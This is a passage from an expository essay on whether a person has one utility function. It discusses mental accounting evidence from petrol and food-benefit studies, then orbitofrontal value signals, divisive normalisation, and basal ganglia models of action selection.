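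Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, looked for the same behaviour at petrol stations. American stations sell regular, midgrade and premium petrol. If all three prices rise by the same amount, a household that has to fill its tank is in the same position as one whose income has fallen by the extra cost of the petrol, so the two should change grades equally often.

The data cover 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 households between 2006 and 2009. A price rise of $1 a gallon costs a typical household about $1,200 a year, and it raised the share of purchases that were regular petrol by 1.4 percentage points. Comparing richer and poorer households implies that losing $1,000 of income raises that share by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the main estimates, losing money to higher petrol prices increased the value households placed on an extra dollar at the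 pump 15 times as much as losing the same amount of other income did. During the recession in late 2008, when petrol prices and incomes were both falling, households moved back to the more expensive grades.

Hastings and Shapiro also found that higher petrol prices had no significant effect on whether the same households chose cheaper orange juice and milk, even though poorer households do buy cheaper brands. The households economised on petrol but not on these groceries, as if a dollar had become more valuable only at the pump. An efficient arbiter would value a dollar the same for both.

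The 15-fold difference involves little money. If each extra dollar a gallon costs a household $1,200 a year, the household buys about 1,200 gallons. If regular costs 20 cents a gallon less than the grade a household gives up, a shift of 1.4 percentage points saves the average household about $3. Most of the $1,200 evidently moves between spending categories. Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices*, used the sharp fall in petrol prices in 2014 to estimate that people spend about a dollar more for each dollar of unexpected, permanent income. This is compatible with a petrol budget that affects the choice of grade but doesn't stop people from spending the savings on other things.

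The American food benefit programme, SNAP, provides a test with more at stake. It gives poor households a monthly sum that they can spend only on groceries. Most recipients would spend more than that on food anyway, so for them the benefit is equivalent to cash. In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Hastings and Shapiro (2018) followed nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. They compared households' spending before and after they joined the programme, used the fact that people often leave it at six-monthly reviews, and examined benefit changes that Congress made in 2008 and 2009.

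All three methods gave similar answers. Each extra dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, while an extra dollar of cash raised it by at most 10 cents. The difference remained among households whose food spending already exceeded their benefits. Recipients also made less effort to save money with coupons and store brands, but only on food the benefits could buy.

If households followed the food label completely, their spending on food would rise by a full dollar, and if they ignored it, by about 10 cents. The actual figure lies in between, as it would under a partly enforced deal. Hastings and Shapiro fitted a model in which households have a default food budget and dislike departing from it. In the model, a household would give up 0.84 per cent of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of a $100 departure. For a household that spends $2,000 a month,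 that is about $17, enough to discourage some departures but not all.

Earlier estimates of the response to food benefits establish its direction better than its size. Hastings and Shapiro cite a study of the original food stamp programme that found an effect of 16 to 32 cents but could not rule out that people treated the stamps like cash. A study of a 2013 cut in benefits found about 30 cents, and one of increases between 2007 and 2010 found 53 to 64.

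Enforcement may also weaken with time. Choe and Kan found in a field experiment, laboratory experiments and existing data that people who set a budget for a single item long in advance were more likely to overspend. They suggest that people get used to the idea of parting with the money, so spending it hurts less. If guilt or the pain of paying enforces a limit, a limit set early may do little to restrain spending when temptation comes.

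### How one planner could produce the same budgets

A planner with one utility function might also choose budgets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of Thaler's Nobel-winning work, treats mental accounting mainly as a way to simplify decisions, and the planner-doer model as a theory of self-control. Each idea explains budgets without any bargaining between subagents.

In Galperti's (2019) model, as Ellis and Freeman describe it, budgets are the best choice for a person who wants to counteract her bias towards the present but still respond to changes in her tastes. Alice's budget illustrates the trade-off. She has £200 a month to spend, and her utility is the sum of the logarithms of what she spends on going out and on clothes. Going out gives her enjoyment immediately, but clothes give her most of their enjoyment later, and her doer counts later enjoyment at half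 its value. In an ordinary month, the planner would like to spend £100 on each, while the doer would spend £133 on going out. In a month with many good concerts, her utility from going out doubles, so the planner would like to spend £133 on it and the doer £160.

The table shows how much of the £200 the planner could give up and still do as well by choosing the split itself:

| Month | Loss with a £100 limit on going out | Loss without a limit |
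|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £0 | £11.40 |
| Many good concerts | £11.00 | £9.50 |

The planner should set the limit unless nearly every month is full of concerts. The doer may still break it. If guilt from breaking the limit lowers the doer's utility by 0.2 units, the doer keeps to it in an ordinary month, when breaking it would gain only 0.08, and breaks it in a month of concerts, when breaking it would gain 0.48. So even a budget that sometimes fails is no evidence that subagents have made a deal. The limit resembles the cap that Brocas and Carrillo's uninformed planner sets.

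Kőszegi and Matějka (2020) derive mental accounts from the cost of attention. Comparing every pair among 20 possible purchases takes 190 comparisons. Sorting the purchases into four categories of five and comparing only within categories takes 40. A person with a single goal might accept some poor choices to save that effort. Her categories would depend on which goods can replace one another, not on which of her subagents wants them.

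The paired gambles favour an explanation of this kind. When students playing for real money were shown the combined results, the share choosing the worse pair fell from 28 per cent to none. A conflict between subagents should persist even after the results are added up. But attention isn't the whole explanation. In a follow-up experiment, Ellis and Freeman prompted participants to examine both parts of each decision. More participants did, but the prompt had only a limited effect on how many combined the parts. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow framers had seen enough to combine the parts but did not.

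People react strongly to overspending an everyday budget and weakly to underspending it, which suggests that these budgets serve to restrain spending. Someone who kept categories only to save effort would have less reason to treat the two so differently. This pattern fits both a planner's commitment and a deal in which each subagent guards its share against the others.

The effect of food benefits is hard to explain by commitment alone. A planner who set the food budget to control a doer would consider all the household's resources, so it should make no difference whether an extra $100 arrived as benefits or as cash. Under the bargaining reading, money labelled as food could strengthen the claim of whichever part wants food, just as paying child benefit to mothers changed what British families bought. But the label could also suggest a default that people don't bother to revise. And because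 the records cover households, some of the effect could come from bargaining between spouses.

A better test would check whether a past temptation still affects the budget after it has ended. Suppose friends visit Alice for a month, and she raises her limit for going out from £100 to £130 because she would otherwise abandon the budget. After they leave, a planner whose aims haven't changed should return the limit to £100. Under an efficient but partly enforced deal, the limit would stay above £100 because the part of her that wanted to go out would keep some of its gain, as the other Alice kept her sixth cake after her offer had expired. Habit could also keep the limit high, so a researcher would need to compare Alice with someone who went out just as much that month but was never tempted to abandon her budget.

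A second test would be to make money easier to track. If an app showed Alice the best use of her next pound across all categories, budgets that exist to save attention should loosen, while those that restrain a doer or protect a subagent's share should stay.

### What the evidence implies for each sense

In the one-problem sense, the answer depends on how much we count as one problem. Someone who takes the sure $240 and the risky loss may maximise a utility function in each decision. But no utility function that rises with money fits both choices together, because the pair she rejected offers the same chances with $10 more in each outcome. The participants who gave the strangers $14 each meet the test across both parts, so some people can combine the parts of at least a small plan.

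The petrol and food studies are evidence against the all-problems sense. Households with the same resources and choices bought different things depending on where a gain or loss came from, which is inconsistent with any fixed utility function over purchases. A utility function that also includes a dislike of departing from a default budget can fit the food results, as Hastings and Shapiro's model does. Whether such a function should count depends on whether people care about the label for its own sake. In the gambles, people don't seem to care about keeping the choices separate, since nearly everyone abandons the worse pair after seeing the totals, but nobody has shown that SNAP recipients would abandon their food budgets as readily.

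Purchases provide almost no evidence about whether a person has one utility function in the inner sense. Thaler and Shefrin's planner has a single objective, but the doer decides what to spend, so the person's behaviour needn't maximise that objective. The same purchases could come from a planner with limited willpower, a set of competing parts, or a few rules of thumb that no part of the person derived from a utility function.

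## Whether the brain measures all options on one scale of value

Neuroscientists can look for a utility function in the inner sense more directly, by recording brain activity while people and animals choose. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain chooses between a glass of juice, a sum of money and an hour's rest by representing the value of each as a signal on one scale and picking the option with the strongest signal. If the hypothesis is true, this signal is the best candidate for such a utility function, because the brain would compute it and act on it.

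In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) requires the scale to represent how much better one option is than another, even when the options are very different, so a ranking alone would not be enough.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published in 2006. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts while the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is in the frontal lobe just above the eyes. A monkey's choices reveal its exchange rate between the juices. If it is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, it values one drop of grape as much as three of apple.

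Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of neuron from this experiment:

| Type of neuron | What its activity tracks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value | The value of one particular juice on offer | Tracks the amount of apple juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey picks |
| Chosen value | The value of whichever juice the monkey picks | Responds equally to one drop of grape and three of apple |
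| Taste | Which juice the monkey picks | Responds to grape in any amount |

The chosen value cells are the strongest evidence for a shared scale, because their activity follows the monkey's own exchange rate between the juices. Their activity was the same whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so the cells weren't just preparing a movement. In later recordings, orbitofrontal activity also reflected delay, probability and effort. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity reflected that trade-off too.

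Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that a cell for apple juice responds in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. This property, called menu invariance, matters for the all-problems sense because if every good keeps its value whatever the alternative, a monkey that follows these values can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with orbitofrontal damage made such circular choices between foods more often than people without it.

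The neurons adjust to the range of offers. A cell that uses its full range of firing rates for offers of 0 to 4 drops of juice will spread the same rates over 0 to 10 drops if the offers get larger. Each drop then changes the cell's activity less, which could make the monkey undervalue that juice. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) found that changing the range of offers didn't change monkeys' preferences, and concluded that the decision circuit corrects for the adjustment. So a change in how neurons encode value doesn't by itself show that the weights behind a choice have changed.

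### Food, money and faces in the scanner

Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) reviewed this work and concluded that a few brain areas appear to represent different rewards on a common scale. In a meta-analysis, they identified the main area as a subregion of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobe and overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

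Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 imaging studies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a region deeper in the brain, rose with value, both for money and for basic rewards such as food. Other regions, including the anterior insula, showed both increases and decreases with value across the studies. A region that responds strongly to both very good and very bad prospects may be tracking how much is at stake, so it is a poor candidate for a scale from worse to better.

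Signals for money and food can occur in the same brain region without sharing a scale. In rats, separate groups of orbitofrontal cells encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, and a scan that averages over many cells might not distinguish them from cells that combine the two. Studies of exchange rates provide better evidence of a shared scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) cites an experiment in which activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces. Walasek and Brown still doubt that the brain has one common currency.

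The human and monkey results also don't match exactly. Imaging studies often find value signals closer to the middle of the brain than the monkey recordings do, in areas with few direct connections to the recorded ones. The tasks and rewards also vary widely, and Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that pooling them may distort which regions appear to be involved. They restricted their meta-analysis to studies that measured how much people would pay.

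### Changing the signal to change the choice

A signal can rise with value without influencing the choice. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested for influence by passing small electric currents through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. The grape cells lie mixed in with the apple cells, so the researchers couldn't stimulate the grape cells alone. Instead they used the fact that each group adjusts to its own range of offers.

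Suppose both groups fire between 0 and 20 times a second, and in one session the value of the grape offers ranges from 0 to 10 and that of the apple offers from 0 to 4. One extra spike a second then corresponds to 0.5 units of value for grape and 0.2 for apple. A weak current that adds two spikes a second to both groups should make grape seem better by 1 unit and apple by 0.4. So the current should make the monkey choose the juice with the wider range more often.

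The monkeys' choices did shift in this direction. Across 97 sessions with two monkeys, the size of the shift correlated moderately (about 0.34) with the difference between the two ranges, so much of the variation between sessions had other causes. But in 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the ranges, and the shift generally followed the ranges.

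Stronger currents disrupted valuation. When the two offers appeared one after the other, a strong current during either offer made monkeys favour the other one. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, later used much weaker currents. Applied during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the juices, these currents made choices more erratic but did not change the exchange rate between the juices. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to help compare values as well as represent them, although the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, also help select the final action.

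These experiments are good evidence that value signals affect monkeys' choices between juices, but weaker evidence that the brain uses a single scale of value. Ballesta and colleagues attribute the shifts to the offer value cells, each of which tracks one juice, whereas the best evidence for a shared scale comes from the chosen value cells.

Results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the inner part of rats' orbitofrontal cortex without affecting their choices between foods (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018), and had earlier found the same for the outer part. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off the outer part in mice, the relative values the mice placed on juices changed erratically (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020). In another task, Miller and colleagues found that switching the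 region off while rats chose had no effect, but switching it off when the rats saw the outcome impaired their learning (*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*). So a value signal in this region may sometimes shape later choices without deciding the present one.

### How a poor option can change a choice between better ones

Even if the brain uses one scale, the signal for an option may depend on what else is available. Louie and colleagues proposed that the brain divides each option's value by a total for the whole menu, much as cells in the visual system adjust to the overall brightness of a scene. This is divisive normalisation. In a simple version, the signal for option i is

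rᵢ = K vᵢ / (σ + Σⱼ vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the option's value, the sum covers every option on the menu, and K and σ are constants.

Suppose Alice values a concert at 10, a dinner at 8 and a lecture at 5, with K = 100 and σ = 2.

| Menu | Concert signal | Dinner signal | Lecture signal | Concert's lead over dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert or dinner | 50 | 40 | – | 10 |
| Concert, dinner or lecture | 40 | 32 | 20 | 8 |

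Dividing every signal by the same number doesn't change their order, so without noise Alice would choose the concert from both menus. But neural signals vary from moment to moment. Suppose noise adds 9 to the dinner's signal. She still picks the concert from the first menu, by 50 to 49, but she picks the dinner when the lecture is on the menu, by 41 to 40. If each signal varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, she chooses the dinner about 8 per cent of the time from the first menu and 13 per cent from the second, where she almost never chooses the lecture.

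A fixed utility function can't explain this, even if we allow for random errors. If neither the utilities nor the pattern of errors depends on the menu, adding a lecture can make Alice choose the dinner less often, but not more often. So a brain with one scale of value can still lack a single utility function in the all-problems sense. Someone who treats the extra dinners as mistakes could reply that Alice's favourite never changes, and that one function still describes what she is aiming for.

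That reply doesn't work if the brain rescales each attribute separately. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (2012) proposes that the signal for each attribute, such as price or quality, depends on the values of that attribute on the menu. Adding an option can then reverse the ranking of two others, even without noise. The arithmetic can be the same as in menu-contingent utilitarianism, where having the option of an all-night shift led the person to work all evening, though she never took that shift.

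Researchers dispute whether divisive normalisation affects real choices. Louie and colleagues reported that people and monkeys chose the better of two options less reliably as the value of a third rose. In 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues reported that they couldn't replicate this in people. Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020) defended the original finding in *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*. According to *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023), most evidence suggests that a third option matters, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the choice between the other two worse or better.

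The neural evidence is mixed too. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada, Louie and colleagues, 2018) found that the formula fitted neurons' activity well when monkeys chose freely but poorly when they had only one option. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found that the formula was a poor description of the values people learned from experience, and describes the evidence for it in the brain's valuation regions as scant. The evidence that context changes choices is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

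### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not compute values at all in many of these experiments. They accept that it can do so when necessary, but they dispute the assumption that it does so by default, on a scale that covers every kind of good.

Hayden and Niv argue that researchers infer value from choices, but choices also reflect habit, attention and the last few outcomes. Different ways of asking people what they prefer give different answers, which is hard to explain if every answer comes from the same internal number. A researcher could let the value depend on recent history, but they warn that the explanation then becomes circular. Brain signals that rise with value might also represent attention, planned movements or the vigour of a response.

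They also point out that people can choose by rules that don't require giving each option an overall value. For example, someone choosing between two flats might take the cheaper one if the rents differ by at least £100, and the larger one otherwise.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £500 | 30 m² |
| B | £550 | 35 m² |
| C | £600 | 40 m² |

She picks flat B over flat A and flat C over flat B because each is larger than the alternative, but she picks A over C because it is cheaper. Her choices are perfectly predictable, yet no utility function over flats can represent them. Hayden and Niv discuss a similar rule, the priority heuristic, which compares options on one attribute at a time and reproduces Allais's pattern of choices and several kinds of circular preference.

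They propose that the brain often learns directly what to do. An agent could have a numerical tendency towards each available action and take actions with higher numbers more often. A good outcome would raise the tendency towards the action that led to it, and a bad outcome would lower it. After practice, the tendencies might be 5 for juice and 2 for water. In the usual versions of this method, adding 10 to both wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, because only the difference between them affects it. The 5 therefore doesn't represent what juice is worth, and the agent can't use it to work out how much rest it would give up for juice.

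Sripada replies that this agent still needs a common currency while it learns. To know how far to raise or lower a tendency, it has to add up the rewards that followed, which may include food, safety and company. That total puts different goods on one scale, even if the agent never uses it to choose. Hayden and Niv had already granted that learning methods which predict total future reward require some common scale for rewards, but they say these rewards needn't have the consistency that economists expect of value.

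The reply shows that value can shape a choice, but not that the brain computes value when it chooses. An agent that follows tendencies it learned last year no longer acts on a utility function in the inner sense. If its needs have since changed, it may keep doing what used to be best.

Sripada concedes that a person who uses a rule of thumb doesn't pick among the options directly by their value, but adds that value may explain why she uses that rule. Lieder and Griffiths model people as learning which strategy best balances accuracy and effort for each kind of problem, and their model did better in experiments than simpler accounts of how people pick a strategy.

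The same idea could settle conflicts between brain systems. In Sripada's example, a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system only recommends B. The brain can't add these outputs together, but it can compare how likely each system is to be right and how much effort each requires. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people plan more when the stakes are higher, but only if planning improves their results. An arbiter like this ranks the systems on one scale. It doesn't maximise a weighted sum of their preferences, because it lets one system decide and ignores how strongly the other favours a different option.

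### Comparable signals and stable weights

The common-currency hypothesis can mean that the brain's signals are comparable, so that a stronger signal for juice than for rest counts in favour of juice. It can also mean that the brain adds up different considerations using the same weights in every choice. The all-problems sense requires something like this second meaning.

In the earlier choice between working and resting, tripling the working part's weight changes the best option from dividing the evening to working all evening. An arbiter that tripled this weight on only some evenings would have no fixed utility function over evenings, even if both parts' signals were always on the same scale.

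Sripada's answer to the problem of inconsistent choices relies on this distinction. Suppose an employer is equally likely to hire either of two job candidates, one with a better personality and one with a better work ethic. If a third candidate closely resembles the first, the third will draw most of their support from the first. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves at random between the attributes while evidence for each candidate builds up on a common scale. When the employer thinks about personality, the two similar candidates split the advantage, but when she thinks about work ethic, the other candidate gets the whole advantage.

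Sripada accepts that standard expected-utility theory can't accommodate such choices, and argues that a common currency in the brain can. But a common currency that accommodates them doesn't provide a single utility function in the all-problems sense. If the employer's attention stayed on one attribute until she decided, she would follow a random dictator rule, with each attribute as a possible dictator.

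Hunger and thirst also change how much an animal wants each reward. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, one reward lost value faster than the other, and both their choices and the activity of their orbitofrontal neurons reflected the change. In *Reward-specific satiety and motivation* (2025), Rolls and colleagues propose that a mechanism in the connections between neurons causes this loss of value.

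This apparent change in weights may not be a real one, because a single function of everything the monkey has consumed could give the tenth drop of a juice less value than the first, whatever else is on offer. To show that the weights had changed, a researcher would have to find different exchange rates in monkeys that were equally hungry and thirsty and faced the same options.

The best evidence for stable weights is that the value neurons encode for one juice doesn't depend on which other juice is offered, and that preferences stay the same when the range of offers changes. Both findings come from trained monkeys choosing between a few juices. They don't show that the exchange rate between juice and rest, or between food and safety, would hold across the much wider range of choices an animal faces outside the laboratory.

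## How the basal ganglia choose between competing actions

Even if the brain values food, water and safety on one scale, it still has to turn those values into movement. An animal can't walk towards food and run from a threat at the same time. Many systems in a vertebrate's brain can start a movement, and several may be active at once, so something has to determine which one controls the muscles.

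Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, act as a central switch between competing actions. In their account, each system that could control the muscles sends a bid whose strength reflects how urgent the action is. A bid for eating, for example, depends on how hungry the animal is and whether it can see food. The strongest bid wins, and the switch blocks the others. If this is right, the basal ganglia are a physical arbiter, at least for movement.

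### Why a central switch saves connections

The competing systems could also resolve the conflict by inhibiting one another directly. Each would then need a connection to every other, which makes n(n − 1) connections for n systems. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection to the switch and one back, or 2n in total. Ten systems need 90 connections without a switch and 20 with one. Adding an eleventh takes 20 more connections without a switch and 2 more with one.

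A central switch needs fewer connections than mutual inhibition only when more than three systems compete, since three systems need six connections either way. The count also leaves out the wiring inside the switch, which may itself use mutual inhibition over short distances. Redgrave and colleagues add that a separate switch lets evolution change how an animal feeds without disturbing how it changes from feeding to fleeing.

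### One round with two bids

A choice between two actions involves four steps:

1. The cortex and other regions send bids to two input structures, the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the overall intensity of firing could serve as the strength of the bid, while its pattern specifies the movement.
2. The output nuclei constantly inhibit the movement centres they connect to, so every action starts out blocked. In primates, their neurons fire about 60 times a second, according to Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*.
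3. Through the direct pathway, the striatum inhibits the output neurons for each action in proportion to its bid. A strong enough bid silences them and releases the action.
4. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons for all the actions, which strengthens the block on the losers.

The striatum may filter out weak bids for action. *Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Gurney and Redgrave, 2002) explains that each of the striatum's main neurons receives up to 30,000 connections, but only a few from any one source, so it fires only when many inputs are active together.

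*A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001) expressed the proposal mathematically, representing each bid as a single number called its salience. Suppose an animal's bid for drinking is 0.8 and its bid for eating is 0.4, and we run one round with the model's original settings, which the simulation software Nengo reproduces.

| Effect on the output neurons | Drinking | Eating |
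|---|---|---|
| Their own constant activity | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Broad excitation from the subthalamic nucleus | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Focused inhibition from the striatum | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Inhibition from the globus pallidus | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Output, which can't fall below zero | 0 | 0.32 |

Each output is 0.16 when there are no bids, so the round releases drinking completely and doubles the block on eating. The globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia, also inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. This keeps additional bids from raising the broad excitation so much that it blocks every action.

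The model doesn't always produce a clear winner. If both bids are 0.8, both outputs fall to 0.09, and each action is partly released.

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II*, found that their model's activity matched recordings from real basal ganglia well. The model's ability to select actions doesn't seem to be only a result of its designers' intentions. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* describes a model that also selected actions, although researchers fitted it to biological measurements without assuming that the circuit selects anything.

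Experiments on animals support the idea that the output nuclei hold actions back. When researchers used a drug to silence the neurons in these nuclei in rats, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and biting it if they could. In another experiment, activating some of the output neurons stopped animals from licking but didn't affect blinking or whisker movements.

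### How dopamine changes the outcome

Dopamine makes actions easier to release. It strengthens the response of the striatal neurons in the direct pathway and weakens that of a second group, whose net effect is to increase the block. In the model, a dopamine level of λ multiplies bids by 1 + λ on the way to the first group and by 1 − λ on the way to the second. The round above used a level of 0.2. Other levels give different results for the same two bids:

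| Dopamine level | Output for drinking | Output for eating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 | Both actions stay blocked |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 | The animal drinks |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | The animal drinks, but eating is partly released |

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, tested an extended version of the model in a small robot. The robot had simulated levels of hunger and fear, and it could follow walls for safety or collect cylinders that stood for food. At dopamine levels from 0.20 to 0.28, it found shelter and then foraged successfully in all 30 trials. At levels from 0.03 to 0.12, it never managed both, and low dopamine made it slow or unable to start moving, much as in Parkinson's disease. High dopamine made it mix movements from different actions, and it failed in every trial at 0.46,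 the highest level tested.

### When the circuit makes the best use of evidence

The bids are often noisy, so the brain also has to decide how long to wait before acting on them. Waiting takes time but makes a mistake less likely. In a common experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks in the direction most of them seem to be moving. Neurons in the cortex fire faster as evidence for each direction builds up.

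Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, showed that the circuit could carry out a statistical test designed for this problem. The test calculates, for each option, the probability that it is the one with the most support, and selects an option as soon as its probability passes a threshold. If yᵢ is the evidence so far for option i, suitably scaled, the output for that option is

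−yᵢ + ln Σₖ exp(yₖ).

This is minus the logarithm of the option's probability, so the output falls as the probability rises. The first term corresponds to focused inhibition from the striatum, and the second to broad excitation from the subthalamic nucleus. Because of the second term, an option needs a larger lead when it has more rivals. To reach a probability of 95 per cent, it needs a lead of 2.9 over a single rival but 5.1 over nine equally supported ones.

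With two options, no other test with the same error rate reaches a decision faster on average. With more than two, the test's average decision time approaches the shortest possible as the permitted error rate approaches zero. The result covers only well-practised tasks, in which the animal already knows which response goes with which signal. It also requires subthalamic neurons to respond exponentially to their input. This is unusual for neurons, but Bogacz and Gurney found that an exponential curve fitted published recordings well.

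The test is optimal for deciding quickly and accurately, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a rustle in the grass is 95 per cent likely to be the wind and 5 per cent likely to be a predator. With a 95 per cent threshold, the animal would carry on eating. An expected-utility maximiser would run if being caught were more than 19 times as bad as running for nothing. The brain could correct for this by amplifying the bid for escape, as Redgrave and colleagues think it must, but the outputs would then no longer represent the probabilities the test requires.

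### What this arbiter enforces

The circuit is good at making one action win at a given moment. *A Robot Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott et al.) reports that in an earlier version of the robot, the block on losing actions rose to 182 per cent of its resting level when one action won cleanly.

The circuit also favours the action already under way. In the extended model, releasing an action sends feedback through the thalamus that strengthens its bid. In the most extreme case that Prescott and colleagues report, a later bid had to reach 176 per cent of the current action's salience to replace it. This advantage stops an animal that is both hungry and thirsty from switching between eating and drinking after every mouthful.

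In this model, the basal ganglia cannot enforce a deal by themselves. Suppose the system for eating gives way this morning in return for a longer turn this afternoon. Nothing in the model records that promise, and in the afternoon the system for drinking can bid as strongly as ever. The deal can hold only if something outside the circuit changes the later bids. A plan in the cortex, for example, could enforce the deal by strengthening the bid for eating, and the basal ganglia would then carry it out. Redgrave and colleagues allow for such influences, since the striatum receives information about context that could raise or lower a bid.

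The circuit doesn't penalise exaggeration either, because it responds only to the strength of a bid. To pick up a cylinder, the robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and then it can't detect the cylinder. The robot's designers therefore had the pick-up system raise its own bid at that point so that it could finish.

When the researchers made every system in the earlier robot exaggerate by adding 0.4 to all the bids, the robot kept switching between looking for a cylinder and trying to pick one up, and it didn't complete a single foraging sequence in five trials. Adding the same amount to every bid doesn't change which is strongest, so an arbiter that simply picked the highest bid would have behaved as before.

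### Dopamine as a training signal

Dopamine might bring the bidders' aims into line, which would reduce the need for deals. Dopamine neurons tend to fire in bursts when an animal gets a reward or when a cue shows that one is coming. Montague and colleagues proposed that these signals help train the striatum by encoding the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. If drinking brings a reward of 6 when the animal expected 4, the difference is +2, and the bid for drinking becomes stronger in similar situations. If it brings only 3, the bid becomes weaker.

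If the same signal trained every bid, each bid's strength would come to reflect how much reward follows when its action wins. The strongest bid would then usually belong to the action best for the animal as a whole, even if each bidder responded to only one need. This would work only if each bid predicted what the animal will actually do next, as the Sarsa subagents learned to do.

Dopamine complicates this picture because it has more than one function. Its background level affects how easily actions are released, while brief bursts may train the bids, so a change in dopamine can alter behaviour without changing what the animal has learned. In a separate 1999 article, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney asked whether the bursts come too early to signal an error in predicted reward. Gurney's group later developed a theory of learning in the striatum in which dopamine does convey such errors. If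 different parts of the striatum received different signals, learning would strengthen bids for different goals, and the conflict between them would remain.

### Competition without a central arbiter

Other neuroscientists doubt that the brain has a central arbiter for action. Paul Cisek, and separately Michael Yoo and Benjamin Hayden, argue that choice emerges from competition spread across many brain areas.

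Competing options need to influence one another. In the simplest model, the race model, evidence for each option builds up independently until one reaches a threshold. *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* points out that two options could cross the threshold together in this model. Mutual inhibition prevents this, because an option with a small lead suppresses its rivals, which then suppress it less, so its lead grows.

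Some animals seem to choose in this way. Redgrave and colleagues describe invertebrate circuits that switch from one behaviour to another after a small change in input, although no part of them is dedicated to switching. They accept that selection probably also happens throughout the vertebrate brain, and claim a special role for the basal ganglia only when the competing systems are far apart.

Humphries and Gurney note that damage to the basal ganglia doesn't stop animals from moving. This shows that other regions can start actions, but not that they can choose between them equally well. The experiments that silenced or activated the output nuclei are stronger evidence that these nuclei control which actions an animal performs. But the nuclei could be essential for releasing an action even if competition elsewhere had already selected it.

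Decision speed may not distinguish the two views either. Bogacz and Gurney compared their model with two others in simulations of choices among ten options, with a 1 per cent error rate. Even a simplified version of their model, before any tuning, took 607 milliseconds on average. A model based on mutual inhibition in the cortex took 628, and the race model took 676. But when they added mutual inhibition in the cortex to their own model, the outputs of the basal ganglia and the decision times stayed the same. The brain could therefore use both kinds of competition, and an observer couldn't detect this from decision times alone.

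A more direct test would hold cortical activity steady, change striatal activity, and see whether the animal takes a different action. If the basal ganglia only release an action chosen elsewhere, the change should affect whether or when the animal acts, but not which action it takes.

### One action without one utility function

Picking the strongest bid can lead to a different choice than maximising a weighted sum. If the two parts in the evening example bid their utilities and the arbiter scores each option by its highest single bid, the two extreme evenings tie at 10 and the divided evening loses with 7. The divided evening wins only if something adds up the parts' bids for each option before the arbiter chooses.

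The brain may do some of this adding. Signals from different sources converge on the same neurons in the striatum, and in the robot, each action's bid is a weighted sum of signals that include hunger and fear. But any such utility function would come from how the brain forms the bids, not from the switch that chooses between them.

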